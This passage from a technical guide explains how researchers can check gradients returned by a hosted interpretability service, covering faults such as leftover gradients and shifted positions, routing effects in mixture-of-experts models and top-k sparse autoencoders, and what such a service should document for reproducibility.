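| The server adds gradients from an earlier call | Identical requests return g, then 2g, then 3g | Repeat the request |
| The host averages over tokens instead of summing | Every entry is too small by the same factor | Double the number of target tokens and see whether the factor doubles |
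| Padding or a hidden system prompt shifts the positions | Nonzero gradients at tokens that can't affect the objective | Use an objective at an early token |
| The server takes the gradient before an edit | The gradient stays the same when the edit changes, or is zero | Nudge the edited value |

**Missing gradients.** As PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016) explains, a tensor's gradient is empty until a backward pass computes it. A server that turns empty gradients into zeros hides the difference between "not computed" and "no effect". Zeros can also be correct, for example at tokens after the one that the objective measures. To tell which case applies, a researcher can nudge the tensor's values slightly and check whether the objective changes. If the server has blocked only one route, such as the one through attention, the gradient will be nonzero but wrong, and the measured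 change in the objective will differ from the change the gradient predicts.

**Leftover gradients.** PyTorch adds each new gradient to the old one unless the program clears the old one first. The model creates new activations on every run, so this fault mainly affects tensors that persist between calls, such as a steering vector stored on the server. It can also affect activations when several backward passes share one forward pass, as in GradDrop. In the doubling test, the second reply would be three times the first, because it would contain the new gradient, 2g, plus the old g.

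**Shifted positions.** The John and Mary sentence has 14 tokens, counting the comma. If the objective is a log-probability computed at the fifth token, "went", the gradient must be zero from the sixth token onward. If the last nonzero gradient is at the 25th token, the server has probably put 20 tokens in front of the sentence.

This test does not work if the server also counts the objective's position from the wrong starting point. The user can then request the token embeddings, which should be identical at the second and tenth tokens because both are "John". To check whether padding shifts the gradients, the user can send the sentence alone and then in a batch with a longer text. The gradients should be at the same positions both times.

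**Gradients before an edit.** After an edit that sets a to (4, 1) in the small example, the server should return the gradient (3, 12). If it still returns (3, 6), it differentiated at the old value. An edit that depends on the old value has two correct gradients. For example, if an edit doubles (2, 1) to (4, 2), the gradient is (6, 12) with respect to the new value and (12, 24) with respect to the old one. The user needs to know which one the service returns.

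### Experts and features that switch on or off

Many large models replace their MLP layers with groups of smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the model runs only those with the highest scores. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) separates the derivative of such a layer into a part from the weights on the chosen experts' outputs and a part from changes in which experts the router chooses. An ordinary backward pass leaves out the second part because the choice stays the same until two scores cross, then changes abruptly.

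Suppose the router scores two experts at 2.0 and 1.9 and uses only the higher-scoring one. A softmax gives them weights of 0.525 and 0.475. The first expert's output is 1 and the second's is 5, so the layer returns 0.525 × 1 = 0.525. If a patch raises the second score to 2.1, the router switches and the layer returns 0.525 × 5 = 2.62. The true effect is a rise of 2.1, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.05 because it includes only the drop in the first expert's weight.

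Some training methods approximate the missing part of the gradient. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes one that sends gradients to every expert's weight, as if the router had made no selection. A host that uses such a method would return gradients that fail the nudge test, so it should tell users about the approximation.

Routing also complicates the comparison with a local run, because a tiny rounding difference can change which expert is chosen when two are nearly tied. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same texts through Qwen3-30B-A3B in two different programs. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

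Ma and colleagues corrected much of this by recording the first program's choices and reusing them in the second. This cut the KL divergence between the programs' predictions from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they measured for a model without experts. If a service returns the router's choices and lets users hold them constant, users can run the nudge and local tests without these jumps. They can also compare patching results with the choices held constant and with the choices free to change, to see how much of an effect comes from changing experts.

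The router's scores vary smoothly, so researchers can use them as objectives. *RouterInterp* (2026) did this in gpt-oss-20b with the routing margin, which measures how close an expert is to being chosen. It used the margin's gradients to find features that influence the choice. Features selected this way predicted routing better than those from two alternative methods in all five layers tested.

Some sparse autoencoders have the same problem because they keep only the k most active features and set the rest to zero. If the last feature kept has a strength of 0.50 and the next has 0.49, a small patch could swap them, but the gradient through the encoder does not reflect the swap. Feature scores computed through the decoder avoid the problem, but scores for edges between features depend on the encoder, so users should check the edge scores with real patches.

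### What the service should document

Researchers can reproduce a result only if they know how the service computed it. At a minimum, the service should document:

- The exact model version, including any quantization. A name such as "Llama 3.1" can refer to several sets of weights.
- The number format of the weights, activations, gradients and sums. "Four-byte" alone is ambiguous because some GPUs have a faster mode, TF32, that stores four-byte numbers but reads only the first 10 bits of each input's fractional part when multiplying matrices.
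- The definition of each hook point, including whether it comes before or after normalization, the activation function and any edit.
- Whether the objective sums or averages over tokens, and whether the count includes the prompt and padding.
- The attention implementation, since fused and ordinary code add numbers in different orders and may round intermediate results differently.

The service should also list its software versions, GPU type and any tokens it adds to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues give a good example for one of their experiments. They list the model revisions, GPU type and versions of PyTorch, Transformers and CUDA, and state that they used four-byte numbers and unfused attention with TF32 turned off.

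They also show that precision can affect a study's conclusions. Their correction for attribution patching reduced the error on the John and Mary task in Gemma-2-9B by 17% when they measured the true effects in 32-bit precision. When they recomputed only the final readout of those effects in 64-bit precision, the reduction fell to about 10%.
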